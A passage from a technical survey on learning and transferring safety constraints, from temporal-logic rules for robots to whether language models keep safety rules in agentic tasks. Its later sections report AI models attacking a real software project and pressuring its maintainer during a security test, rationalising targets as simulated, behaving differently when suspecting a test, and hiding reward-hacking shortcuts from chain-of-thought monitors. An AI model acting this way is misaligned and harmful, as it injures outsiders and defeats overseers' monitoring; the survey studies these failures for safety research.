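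If the user also objects to Monday's entry, they want the rule "never be in the kitchen while the stove is on", which a limit on single states can express. Temporal logic is a formal language that makes such differences explicit.

### Always, eventually and until

A formula in temporal logic combines predicates, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". It joins them with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators that refer to time:

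| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| always A | A holds at every step from now on |
| eventually A | A holds at least once, now or later |
| A until B | A holds at least until B first holds, and B must happen |

These definitions come from *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The requirement that B happen is easy to overlook. If the stove stays on all day, the robot violates "not in the kitchen until the stove is off" even if it never enters the kitchen. A designer can permit this case by adding "or always not in the kitchen".

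Linear temporal logic uses predicates that are simply true or false. Signal temporal logic builds its predicates from measurements, such as "speed is at most 0.3 m/s", and can attach time limits to the operators, such as "eventually, within 10 seconds".

### How far a trajectory is from violation

Measurements also make it possible to calculate a robustness score, which is positive if a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) describes this score as a signed distance and uses it to rank demonstrations against user-supplied formulas.

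The score of "speed is at most 0.3" is 0.3 − v, where v is the speed. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, list the rules for combining such scores, where ρ stands for the score:

- not A: −ρ(A)
- A and B: the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
- A or B: the larger of the two
- if A, then B: the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B)
- always A: the smallest ρ(A) at any step
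- eventually A: the largest ρ(A) at any step

Consider the rule "always, if a person is within 1 m, speed is at most 0.3 m/s". If d is the distance to the person and v is the speed, "within 1 m" has the score 1 − d. The score for the if-then condition at each step is therefore max(d − 1, 0.3 − v).

| Distance d | Speed v | d − 1 | 0.3 − v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.8 m/s | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
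| 1.2 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 m | 0.25 m/s | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 m | 0.4 m/s | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The "always" operator takes the smallest score, so the trajectory scores −0.1 and violates the rule. The first two steps are safe because the person is far enough away, and the third is safe because the robot is slow.

The size of the score depends on the units. The second step scores 0.2 in metres but 20 in centimetres, although the robot is no safer. Changing the units never changes the sign, but it can change which violations a learning program treats as most serious. Puranic and colleagues suggest limiting the scores to a fixed range to make them comparable.

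For "A until B", the program calculates a value for each step at which B could take over, which is the smaller of ρ(B) at that step and the lowest ρ(A) up to then. The score is the largest of these values. Suppose a robot must stay more than 0.25 from a blue region until it is within 0.08 of a green one. Over three steps, its distances to blue are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, and its distances to green are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. It is close enough to green only at the third step, with a score of 0.03. Its lowest score for avoiding blue is 0.05, so the trajectory satisfies the rule by a margin of 0.03.

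### One formula, several groundings

The rule about people can also use semantic predicates, which describe what a situation means instead of naming a measurement: "always, if a person is near, move slowly". A labelling function grounds the formula by determining which predicates are true in each state. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives the example predicate "the robot is in the lab". The lab has different coordinates in another building, but a formula that mentions the lab stays the same.

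*SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of robot arms, has 20 temporal logic formulas built from 52 predicates. Two simulators use exactly the same formulas. To add another simulator, a programmer writes one module that calculates the predicates. Calculating them is easier in simulation than on a real robot, because the module can read every contact and position directly from the simulator.

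Liu, Yang and colleagues separate the formula from the places it mentions. Their system, Lang2LTL, turns "go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank" into "go to A, but only after visiting B". A language model translates this into the formula "eventually A, and not A until B", and the system then looks up A and B on a map of the new city. Across 21 cities, it recognised 98.0% of phrases referring to places and matched 98.2% of them to the right place. Accuracy fell when the formula had a new structure, which Liu and colleagues describe as an open problem.

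A map supplies these groundings but a camera image does not, so *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) takes the safety rules as given and trains a network to recognise their predicates in images. The training labels can mark whether an image satisfies or violates a whole rule. If an image violates "if a person is near, move slowly", a person must be near and the robot must be fast. If the image satisfies the rule, three combinations of distance and speed are possible, so the label gives less information about each predicate.

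Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) show in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* that a program can even learn the grounding from rewards alone. Their agent is given a formula and earns 1 for satisfying it and −1 for making it impossible to satisfy. In a grid world where the agent had to collect items in order and avoid a forbidden type of cell, it averaged 0.990, compared with 0.992 for an agent given the true predicates.

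In a continuous environment, the grounding was more than 95% accurate, but the agent still failed at the avoidance tasks. The agent with the true predicates also failed, which shows that recognising a danger is not enough to avoid it.

### How *ILCL* searches for a formula

All these systems are given the rule. *ILCL* instead learns the formula, including its operators and thresholds, from demonstrations and a known task reward. It builds on the multi-task game of Kim and colleagues, in which one player chooses the constraint and the other trains a policy under it.

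The constraint player uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by recombining and changing the best ones:

1. For each measurement, create the predicates "below θ" and "above θ", where θ is an unknown threshold. Combine them into short formulas such as "always A" and "A until B", and add some longer random ones.
2. For each formula, find the thresholds that give it the best score. The score is the share of earlier policies' trajectories that the formula forbids. It drops to zero if the formula forbids even one demonstration.
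3. Subtract a penalty for long formulas and keep the best candidates.
4. Create new candidates by swapping parts between formulas, replacing or removing a part, or inserting an operator. Then return to step 2, for up to four or five cycles.

The policy player then looks for the policy with the highest reward under the selected formula. The program adds that policy's trajectories to the earlier ones, and in the next round it searches for a formula that forbids as many of them as possible. After the last round, the program keeps the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrator.

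### Turning a trajectory's cost into costs for single steps

The first of the policy player's two difficulties is that the current state does not show what has already happened. The program therefore converts the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of stages, and adds the current stage to the state. For the kitchen rule, the stages are "stove has not been off yet", "stove has been off" and "rule broken". The robot's state at 11:00 now differs between Monday and Tuesday.

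The second difficulty is that a formula judges the whole trajectory, while reinforcement learning works best with feedback at every step. The program first calculates a cost for the trajectory:

trajectory cost = α · (1 if violated, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) · min(violation, Υ) / Υ

The violation is −ρ if the robustness ρ is negative, and 0 otherwise. The constant α balances the two parts, and Υ limits the effect of very large violations.

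Each step (a state, a stage and an action) then receives the average cost of all recorded trajectories that contain it. Suppose the robot walks down the hall in four recorded trajectories and enters the kitchen too early in one of them. That trajectory has a cost of 1 and the other three have a cost of 0, so the step in the hall receives a cost of 0.25.

| Step | Trajectories that contain it | Cost of the step |
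|---|---|---|
| Walking down the hall | one bad, three good | 0.25 |
| Entering before the stove has been off | one bad | 1 |
| Entering after the stove has been off | three good | 0 |

The harmless walk down the hall also gets a cost, but that cost shrinks as the robot records more good trajectories. The policy learns to avoid the early entry without anyone marking the step where the violation occurred.

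### Transfer to new regions, surfaces and holes

The researchers tested *ILCL* on four simulated tasks:

- Avoid red regions always, and blue regions until reaching a green one.
- Visit red, green and blue regions in that order.
- Press on a surface between two points and avoid contact elsewhere.
- Insert a peg into a shallow hole while keeping it in contact with the hole and the gripper at the right stages.

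The new environments had different regions in a larger area, differently curved surfaces, or holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees instead of at most 10. In each one, the program trained a new policy with the old formula as its constraint.

The comparison methods were those of Anwar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, transferable constraint learning, and two imitation methods that divide behaviour into stages. In the new environments, all five violated the true constraint in more than 85.9% of runs, except that one of the imitation methods had a lower rate on the surface task, but it often got stuck at the starting point. *ILCL* had the lowest violation rate on every task and earned high rewards.

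The first three comparison methods learn constraints on single states and actions, so they could not represent these rules. All methods received the same features, chosen because the true constraint depends on them. In the first task, these included the distance to the nearest region of each colour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that temporal structure helps when the right features are known, but it does not test whether a program can find those features.

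On the peg task, even the best method violated the true constraint in 63.3% of runs. The violations were small, and the measure counts a run as a violation even if it breaks the constraint at only one step. The researchers also attribute the violations to the policy training, which treats the formula as a soft constraint, so the policy can violate it to gain more reward.

Another test evaluated the formulas separately from this problem. For one example formula per task, it measured how often runs that satisfied the formula still violated the true constraint.

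| Task | Runs that violated the true constraint |
|---|---|
| Avoiding red and blue | 1.3% |
| Visiting three regions in order | 18.5% |
| Pressing on a surface | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | 11.2% |

The 11.2% for the peg suggests that much of the 63.3% came from policies that violated the learned formula, not from errors in the formula. Small errors in the thresholds can still matter. In the task with three regions, the robot had to come within 0.04 of blue, but the learned threshold was 0.041, so a robot that stopped at 0.0405 would satisfy the learned formula but violate the true one.

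The researchers also used the peg constraint, learned in simulation, on a real robot arm. The arm inserted the peg into holes tilted at 90, 60 and −25 degrees while keeping stable contact. The paper reports no success rate. The formula transferred from simulation, but the policy still needed four hours of training on the real arm for each hole.

The features also contribute to the success. In the simulated task, the program measures the positions and angles of the peg and gripper relative to the hole, so "tilt the peg by 35 degrees" means the same thing for every hole. Visual markers on the real hole, peg and gripper made these measurements possible.

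### Templates with learned thresholds

A simpler approach is to fix the structure of the formula and learn only its numbers. Yifru and Baheri start with a template such as "always, the robot's x position is between a and b", and a few trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. Their program chooses the numbers that minimise

½ · (share of safe trajectories rejected + share of unsafe trajectories accepted)

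It then trains a policy under this formula, asks a person to label new trajectories, and repeats the process until enough of them are safe. In the experiments, the labels came from the true formula instead of a person. The resulting policies performed almost as well as those trained with the true constraint.

Whether the learned constraint transfers depends on which parameters the template leaves to be learned. In one experiment, the robot had to avoid eight circular hazards, and the program learned the x and y coordinates of their centres, 16 numbers in all. These numbers fit only one layout. A template based on the distance to the nearest hazard would need only the minimum distance, which could apply to other layouts. These templates all have the form "always not", so they can restrict individual states but not the order of events.

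In an earlier paper, *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2023) used an evolutionary search to find the structure as well, but tested it only in grid worlds.

### Rules from decision trees

Logical rules can be readable without temporal operators. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) draw boxes around the demonstrated behaviour in feature space and forbid everything outside them. They turn the boxes into rules such as "x between 0.1 and 0.7, and y above 0.3, is forbidden".

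This produces many unnecessary prohibitions, so the program trains a policy and deletes the rules that the policy rarely violates during training. But a policy with a different goal may need some of the deleted rules.

Baert and colleagues tested transfer between two simulated robots, Point and Car, and between two tasks with hazards. In Goal, the robot had to reach a place, and in Push, it had to push a box there. The table shows some of the average results, where cost measures violations of the true constraint.

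| Rules learned from | Used for | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | Point, Goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car, Goal | Point, Goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point, Push | Point, Goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Point, Push | Point, Push | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Point, Goal | Point, Push | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Changing the robot reduced the reward only slightly but raised the cost by almost half. Changing the task was worse. The rules from Push were so strict that the robot hardly achieved anything in Goal, while the rules from Goal were too lenient for Push and doubled the cost.

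The rules learned from recordings of German motorways show how readability helps. One forbids speeds below 20.67 m/s (about 74 km/h) and above 47.47 m/s (about 171 km/h). Any reader can tell that this would be dangerous in a town. Another pushes the car into a lane further left in certain traffic, which Baert and colleagues themselves call debatable.

### Transferring a formula to speed up learning

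*Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019) uses formulas to transfer knowledge about a task. In its example, a robot has to stay in a green region for 4 time units and then reach a yellow one before a deadline. In the target task, the regions are in different places and the robot has to stay in the green one for 5 units.

The program infers a formula for each task from successful and failed trajectories. If the two formulas have the same structure, it matches their regions and clocks, then uses the action values the robot learned in the source task as a starting point for the target task. Tracking the stages of the formula reduced the experience needed by up to a factor of 10, and transferring the values reduced it by up to another factor of 10.

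This gives the robot a head start in learning but does not guarantee safety. The program needs trajectories from the target, including failures, to infer the second formula, and the robot continues to learn there by trial and error.

### Agents that follow unseen formulas

*ILCL* trains a new policy for every environment, which takes time. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, an agent that can follow a new formula without further training. It converts the formula into an automaton and reads the next subgoal from it: something to reach and a set of things to avoid. For "not in the kitchen until the stove is off", the agent has to reach a state where the stove is off and avoid the kitchen until then.

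During training, the agent practises single subgoals chosen at random and treats the things to avoid as hard constraints. A long formula is therefore a longer series of familiar subgoals. If the agent cannot reach a subgoal in time, it tries another one that also satisfies the formula.

In a simulated environment with coloured regions, the agent satisfied four complex formulas in 98% of runs and violated them in 1%. The agent with the next highest success rate satisfied them in 87% and violated them in 3%. The researchers also tested tasks without an end, using runs ten times as long as in training. The first agent's violation rates on these tasks were 3% to 7%, compared with 13% to 40% for two earlier agents.

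Guo and colleagues assume that the agent can tell which predicates are true in each state. Another difficulty is that many earlier agents do poorly when several predicates are true at once, according to *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025).

These agents obey a formula but do not learn one, so they could complement a program that does.

| Work | What the program learns | What people supply |
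|---|---|---|
| *ILCL* | Complete formula | Demonstrations, reward and features |
| Yifru and Baheri (2024) | Numbers in a formula | Template, reward and labelled trajectories |
| Baert and colleagues | Rules without time | Demonstrations and features |
| Xu and Topcu | Formula for the task | Labelled trajectories from both tasks |
| Pannacci and colleagues | Grounding and policy | Formulas and rewards |
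| Guo and colleagues | Policy for any formula | Formula and grounding |

A user could pass a formula from *ILCL* to an agent like GenZ-LTL instead of training a new policy for each environment. None of these papers tests this combination.

### Missing predicates and competing formulas

A formula can only constrain what its predicates describe. Each predicate in *ILCL* compares one measurement with one constant. If the measurements are speed and the distance to the next car, no single predicate can express "keep a gap of 2 seconds", because the required distance changes with speed. Several pairs of limits could approximate the rule, but the penalty for long formulas makes *ILCL* less likely to choose them. Supplying the time gap as another measurement would be better.

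Adding measurements makes the search larger. With n measurements, *ILCL* can form 6n + 8n² basic formulas. That is 860 for the 10 measurements in the navigation tasks and 4,004 for the 22 in the peg task, so the researchers use only a sample of them. Joining two of the 860 with a single operator gives about 740,000 possibilities. The program has to fit thresholds for every candidate it tries and train a policy in every round.

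With more candidate formulas, more of them will also fit the same data. If the stove is turned off at 9:00 every day and the robot's demonstrator always waits for that before starting, "wait until the stove is off" and "wait until 9:00" fit equally well. But if someone cooks until noon, a robot that learned the second rule will start while the stove is still on.

Methods differ in how they choose between such formulas. *ILCL* favours short formulas that forbid much of what earlier policies did. Xu and Topcu favour the most informative formula, the one that the fewest random trajectories would satisfy. Neither preference is evidence of what the demonstrator meant, and favouring restrictive formulas can make a constraint too conservative.

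The user can sometimes settle which formula a request means. In *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022) generate nine formulas for "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube". Asking the user whether the order matters eliminates six. The program tests the remaining three on a demonstration and on shortened versions of it, which it treats as failures because a person who could have stopped earlier would have done so. The vocabulary for the paper's grid world has only 15 predicates, so a request outside it has no correct translation.

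### Thresholds and false readings

Replacing "within 1 m" with "near" only moves the threshold from the formula to the grounding. Someone who transfers the formula to a new machine still has to set this distance, for example to allow for weaker brakes.

Even with the right formula and threshold, a perception error can hide a violation. In the last step of the worked example, the robot moves at 0.4 m/s with a person 0.6 m away, and the score is −0.1. If the camera measures 1.1 m instead, the score becomes 0.1 and the program detects no violation. If the error is never more than 0.5 m, subtracting 0.5 m from every measured distance prevents this, but it also slows the robot down near people up to 2 m away. No margin helps if the camera misses the person completely.

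Rules about the order of events are especially sensitive to false readings, because a single one can have a lasting effect. Pannacci and colleagues note that grounding errors carry over into the part of the formula the agent still has to satisfy. In the kitchen example, one false reading that the stove is off moves the automaton to the next stage, and the robot is allowed to enter from then on. If each reading has a 1% chance of this error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 readings is 63%.

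Requiring several such reports in a row would help, but their errors are often correlated, as with CORE's repeated images. For example, a pot that hides the flame from the camera can make several consecutive reports wrong.

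## Checking whether language models carry safety rules into new settings

An engineer can move a cost function, a sentence given to a filter or a temporal logic formula to another machine, because each is separate from the policy it constrains. But most of what a language model learns about safety is held in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The same weights produce the model's grammar, factual knowledge and refusals, so nobody can cut out the part that stops it from helping with a burglary and install it elsewhere.

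Transfer therefore means that the whole model moves into a new setting, and the question is whether its behaviour there still follows the rule.

### How a language model learns a rule

Developers start with a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then teach it rules in several ways, usually in combination:

- Examples. People write good answers, including refusals, and training makes similar answers more likely.
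- Preferences. People choose the better of two answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well with it.
- Written rules. The developer writes the rules down, often with reasons. A model uses this text to revise answers or to judge which of two answers follows the rules better, and the results become training data. Anthropic described an early version in 2022 as Constitutional AI.

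Learning from preferences usually combines the safety rule and the task into one score, as in Lin and Brown's experiments. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, add that a reward model can give high scores to tone, formality or length instead of what people meant by their choices. This is the same problem as learning features that only happen to accompany the danger.

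Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm, then uses them as the reward and the cost in a constrained Markov decision process. A developer could reuse the harm score to train another model, but the finished language model doesn't keep helpfulness and harm separate, as in ordinary RLHF.

Developers also place classifiers around a model to block dangerous requests and answers. These classifiers are separate components, like the language-conditioned filters for robots, and can be moved. Evaluators have to switch the classifiers off to test the model's own rules.

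### From conversation to other settings

In a conversation, the state is the text so far, and an action adds a token. The action's effect is completely predictable, and harm occurs only if a person acts on the answer. Once the model has tools, it can run programs, change files and send messages. Whether an action is harmful then depends on facts outside the text, such as who owns a server.

The situation that calls for the rule also changes. A typical refusal example begins with a person asking for something harmful. During a task, the request may be harmless, but the model itself may come up with a harmful step to reach the goal.

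Putting a request in another language or in an image changes the input but not the facts. A rule against revealing someone's home address applies equally to a request in English, a request in Yoruba and a photograph of a handwritten note. A model that refuses because of what the request means should follow the rule in all three cases, but one that relies on English phrases may not. A model that complies with the Yoruba request may also have misunderstood it. Testers can check this by asking the model to translate the request, since a correct translation shows that it understood.

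Longer tasks add a memory problem. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a program periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary the model writes. An error in the summary then affects everything that follows, like the single false reading that lets the robot into the kitchen. A summary error had this effect in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

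### The same facts as a question and as a task

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

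The testers had relied on the models' alignment training to carry over to the exercise. The security news site Cyber Daily quotes AISI on instructions not to manipulate people: for models with alignment training, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". A configuration error had also left the exercise without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards unconventional approaches.

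Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then compared how the model judged the attack with what it did:

1. They had the model's work summarised just before it submitted the malicious code, and removed words such as "persona" that wrongly described real people as simulated.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.
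3. In some runs, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator invented the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

Both settings give the model the same facts but different tasks. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications. Continuing the attack includes preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action.

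Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently continued in situations where they answered that continuing would harm real people. A seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behavior depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. Asking about harm may make the models answer more cautiously.

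### How the rule got lost

Models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

In others it came up, but the model concluded that the target was simulated. This resembles a grounding error, in which the formula is right but the model misjudges a predicate such as "this is a real person". Random errors would sometimes go in one direction and sometimes in the other, but Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from the models' answers, and all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file.

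The researchers also tested the effect of a longer task by questioning Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the task progressed, the model more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that training may have favoured reasoning whose conclusions help complete the task, but describe their evidence as relatively indirect. Anthropic found a similar failure in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

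The comparison shows that a model's correct answer about a rule is poor evidence that it will follow the rule. AISI had no detailed information about the training, which may have covered both conversation and tool use, so the comparison doesn't show that the model learned the rule in conversation and then failed to apply it when using tools. The experiment also starts in the middle of an attack, so it only tests whether a model stops.

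### How often models begin an attack

A second evaluation covers the beginning, using 100 simulated security exercises, each with a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
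| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score but very different chances of holding back in new settings. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might proceed where the attack is easier. The score alone doesn't show why a model held back, just as a demonstrator's path doesn't show whether they avoided a place because it was forbidden or because there was nothing to gain there. Here, the models' written reasoning helps to resolve the ambiguity.

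The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. These models recognised that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would act as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have learned the rule better, or they may follow it mainly when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may not reflect what it would do with real tools, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the tool results were fabricated.

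The question of transfer also applies to other signs of progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The warning in the title is also a claim about transfer, because it depends on behaviour carrying over from low-stakes tasks to high-stakes ones.

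### Written rules and the reasons for them

Training a model on the reasons for a rule should help it handle cases that the rule's author did not foresee. For example, a rule might forbid attacks on machines outside a given list. A model that has learned only the rule may treat deceiving a person as allowed, because the rule covers only machines. If it has also learned that the rule protects people who never agreed to take part, it has a reason not to deceive that person.

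However, a model can apply a reason correctly only if it has the facts right, and some of the invalid arguments show that a rule can lead the model to misread them. In one, Mythos 5 reasoned that a responsible exercise would never send anyone to attack a stranger, so this maintainer must be part of the exercise. The principle is sound, but the conclusion follows only if the attack was the intended solution. The model had evidently learned what responsible testers do, and used that knowledge to justify the violation.

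The AISI results cannot show whether training on reasons transfers better than training on rules alone, because the models also differ in size, age and many details of their training. A controlled comparison would train two copies of the same model, one on the rules and the other on the rules with reasons, and give both the same test in conversation and during a task.

An explicit instruction not to attack was far more effective than facts from which the model could have inferred it, but it was still not reliable. When the researchers added this instruction to the summary alongside the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, down from 25 of 25. The researchers note that such limits would often be in the user's instructions instead of a summary, so the failure rate there could be different.

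### Training that changed the reasoning more than the behaviour

Much of this evidence comes from reading the models' reasoning. An analysis in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows how training can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google examined an existing training run for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

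During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation of what this means for someone who monitors the reasoning assumes 100 shortcuts at the start. It treats the 26% as an increase in the number of shortcuts, although Google measured only features associated with them.

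| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement, even though the number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, shortcut-related words stayed about as frequent throughout. This supports the explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

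In constraint-learning terms, the training acted on talk about violations, a feature that accompanies them, so the model could stop mentioning the shortcuts and still take them.

All the figures come from one kind of training, so the case does not test transfer to a new setting. The run was also small and was not part of any model Google released. The case still matters here because, after such training, clean reasoning in a new setting is no longer evidence of clean behaviour.

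Penalising the wording of a model's answers may unintentionally change its reasoning too, even if the reasoning is not penalised directly. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on text puzzles while penalising certain words in its answers. The note explains that the answer depends on the reasoning before it, so reasoning that looks safe can make a safe-looking answer more likely, and training then reinforces both.

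Motivated reasoning can mislead a monitor even without such pressure. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as justified.

### An attempt to infer constraints for text agents

Chua and colleagues try to bring the training of language models closer to inverse constraint learning. Their framework, published in April 2025, uses examples of good and bad behaviour to learn a reward and one or more cost functions, such as one for toxic language and one for false statements. It then trains the model to earn reward while keeping each cost below a limit. To prepare the model for new settings, training would vary the text, for instance by adding spelling mistakes, and would concentrate on the worst outcomes.

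The experiment is much smaller than this plan. An agent moves through a grid of 25 cells, which the program describes in sentences such as "You are in room (2, 1)". It must cross from one corner to the opposite one without entering a dangerous cell. After 100 rounds of training, a second dangerous cell appears. The simplest version of the agent stores the learned constraint as a table with one number for each cell and direction. Another version uses DistilBERT, a small language model.

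The table shows averages over ten trials, before and after the change. An agent can violate the constraint more than once per attempt.

| Agent and constraint | Reached the goal safely | Violations per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Table, learned | 20.5%, then 23.1% | 0.83, then 1.52 |
| Table, written by hand | 21.4%, then 21.2% | 1.10, then 1.86 |
| Table, none | 16.1%, then 18.9% | 1.76, then 2.59 |
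| DistilBERT, learned | 20%, then 20% | 0, then 0 |
| DistilBERT, written by hand | 90%, then 90% | 0.08, then 0.04 |
| DistilBERT, none | 29.6%, then 28.9% | 1.34, then 2.18 |

The agent with zero violations, which the abstract highlights, reached the goal in only a fifth of its attempts. Its results varied between trials about as much as they would if it had always succeeded in two trials and never in the other eight. With a handwritten constraint, the same model succeeded in 90% of attempts with few violations, so the learned constraint was probably too conservative or the training unreliable. For the agents with tables, the difference between learned and handwritten constraints is small compared with the variation between trials.

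The experiment shows that the constraint can be relearned, but it does not test transfer in the strict sense. After the second dangerous cell appeared, the program received new demonstrations that reflected it and continued to train both the constraint and the policy. A constraint tied to individual cells could not have anticipated the new danger without this further training.

Chua and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept. Sentences describe the agent's position, but the table holds probabilities rather than a rule that a person could read and apply elsewhere, so the experiment also doesn't test learning rules in natural language. The agent subtracts half the learned cost from its reward, so a larger reward at the goal could cancel the constraint, as with a reward correction.

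### Which parts of the theory apply

A language model can be described as a constrained Markov decision process, with text as the state and tokens as the actions. But Yue and colleagues' safety guarantee requires an explicit cost function that stays fixed while a program trains a new policy under it, and a language model usually has no such function. Training the model for a new kind of task also changes the same weights that hold its safety rules, so it can unintentionally weaken them.

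The theory's warnings apply to language models better than its guarantees do. Examples of good behaviour, whether from drivers or chat transcripts, are consistent with several possible rules. A penalty large enough in training may also be too small when a new task offers more reward. The attacks by Mythos 5 fit this pattern, but nobody has measured what its training rewarded and penalised, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

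Unlike a moving car, a model working on a computer can usually stop before its next action, so for many harms its backward reachable tube is hardly larger than the failure set. The exceptions are actions it cannot undo, such as sending a message or starting a program that keeps running without it. A check on these actions has to come before the model takes them. When the models in AISI's replication stopped attacking, they typically did not undo what they had already done to the maintainer.

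The results for explicit constraints apply most directly to safeguards that remain outside the model, such as a classifier, a limit on which servers the model can reach, or a list of permitted actions. An engineer can inspect, move and test these safeguards separately. AISI responded to the incident mainly by improving safeguards of this kind, the isolation and monitoring of its tests, so that a model could not cause harm even if it tried.

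## Testing a transferred constraint before relying on it

If a learned constraint is separate from the policy, an engineer can test it by keeping it fixed, changing the policy, task or environment around it, and looking for errors. Watching one policy behave safely is not enough, because it may do so for reasons unrelated to the constraint.

### The test procedure

1. Fix the learned constraint, including its thresholds, before looking at any test results.
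2. Change one thing in the target at a time, such as the goal, the layout or the brakes. Then test the combinations that will occur in real use.
3. Train or plan a new policy under the constraint in each target, with several random seeds.
4. Run the policies and record every violation of the true constraint.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with no constraint and with the true constraint, using the same optimiser. Also run the copied source policy.

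Step 4 requires the true constraint, which is missing when people want to learn one. Researchers usually choose a rule they can write down and hide it from the learning program. On a real machine, people can judge recorded runs instead, since recognising a violation is often easier than writing the rule.

The tests of *ILCL* follow most of this procedure, but the new navigation environments changed the regions, area size and run length at once, so it would be unclear which change caused a failure there.

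If a policy run without a constraint never violates the true constraint, the test is too easy to show whether a learned constraint prevents violations. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore chose limits that an agent tends to break when it is not given them.

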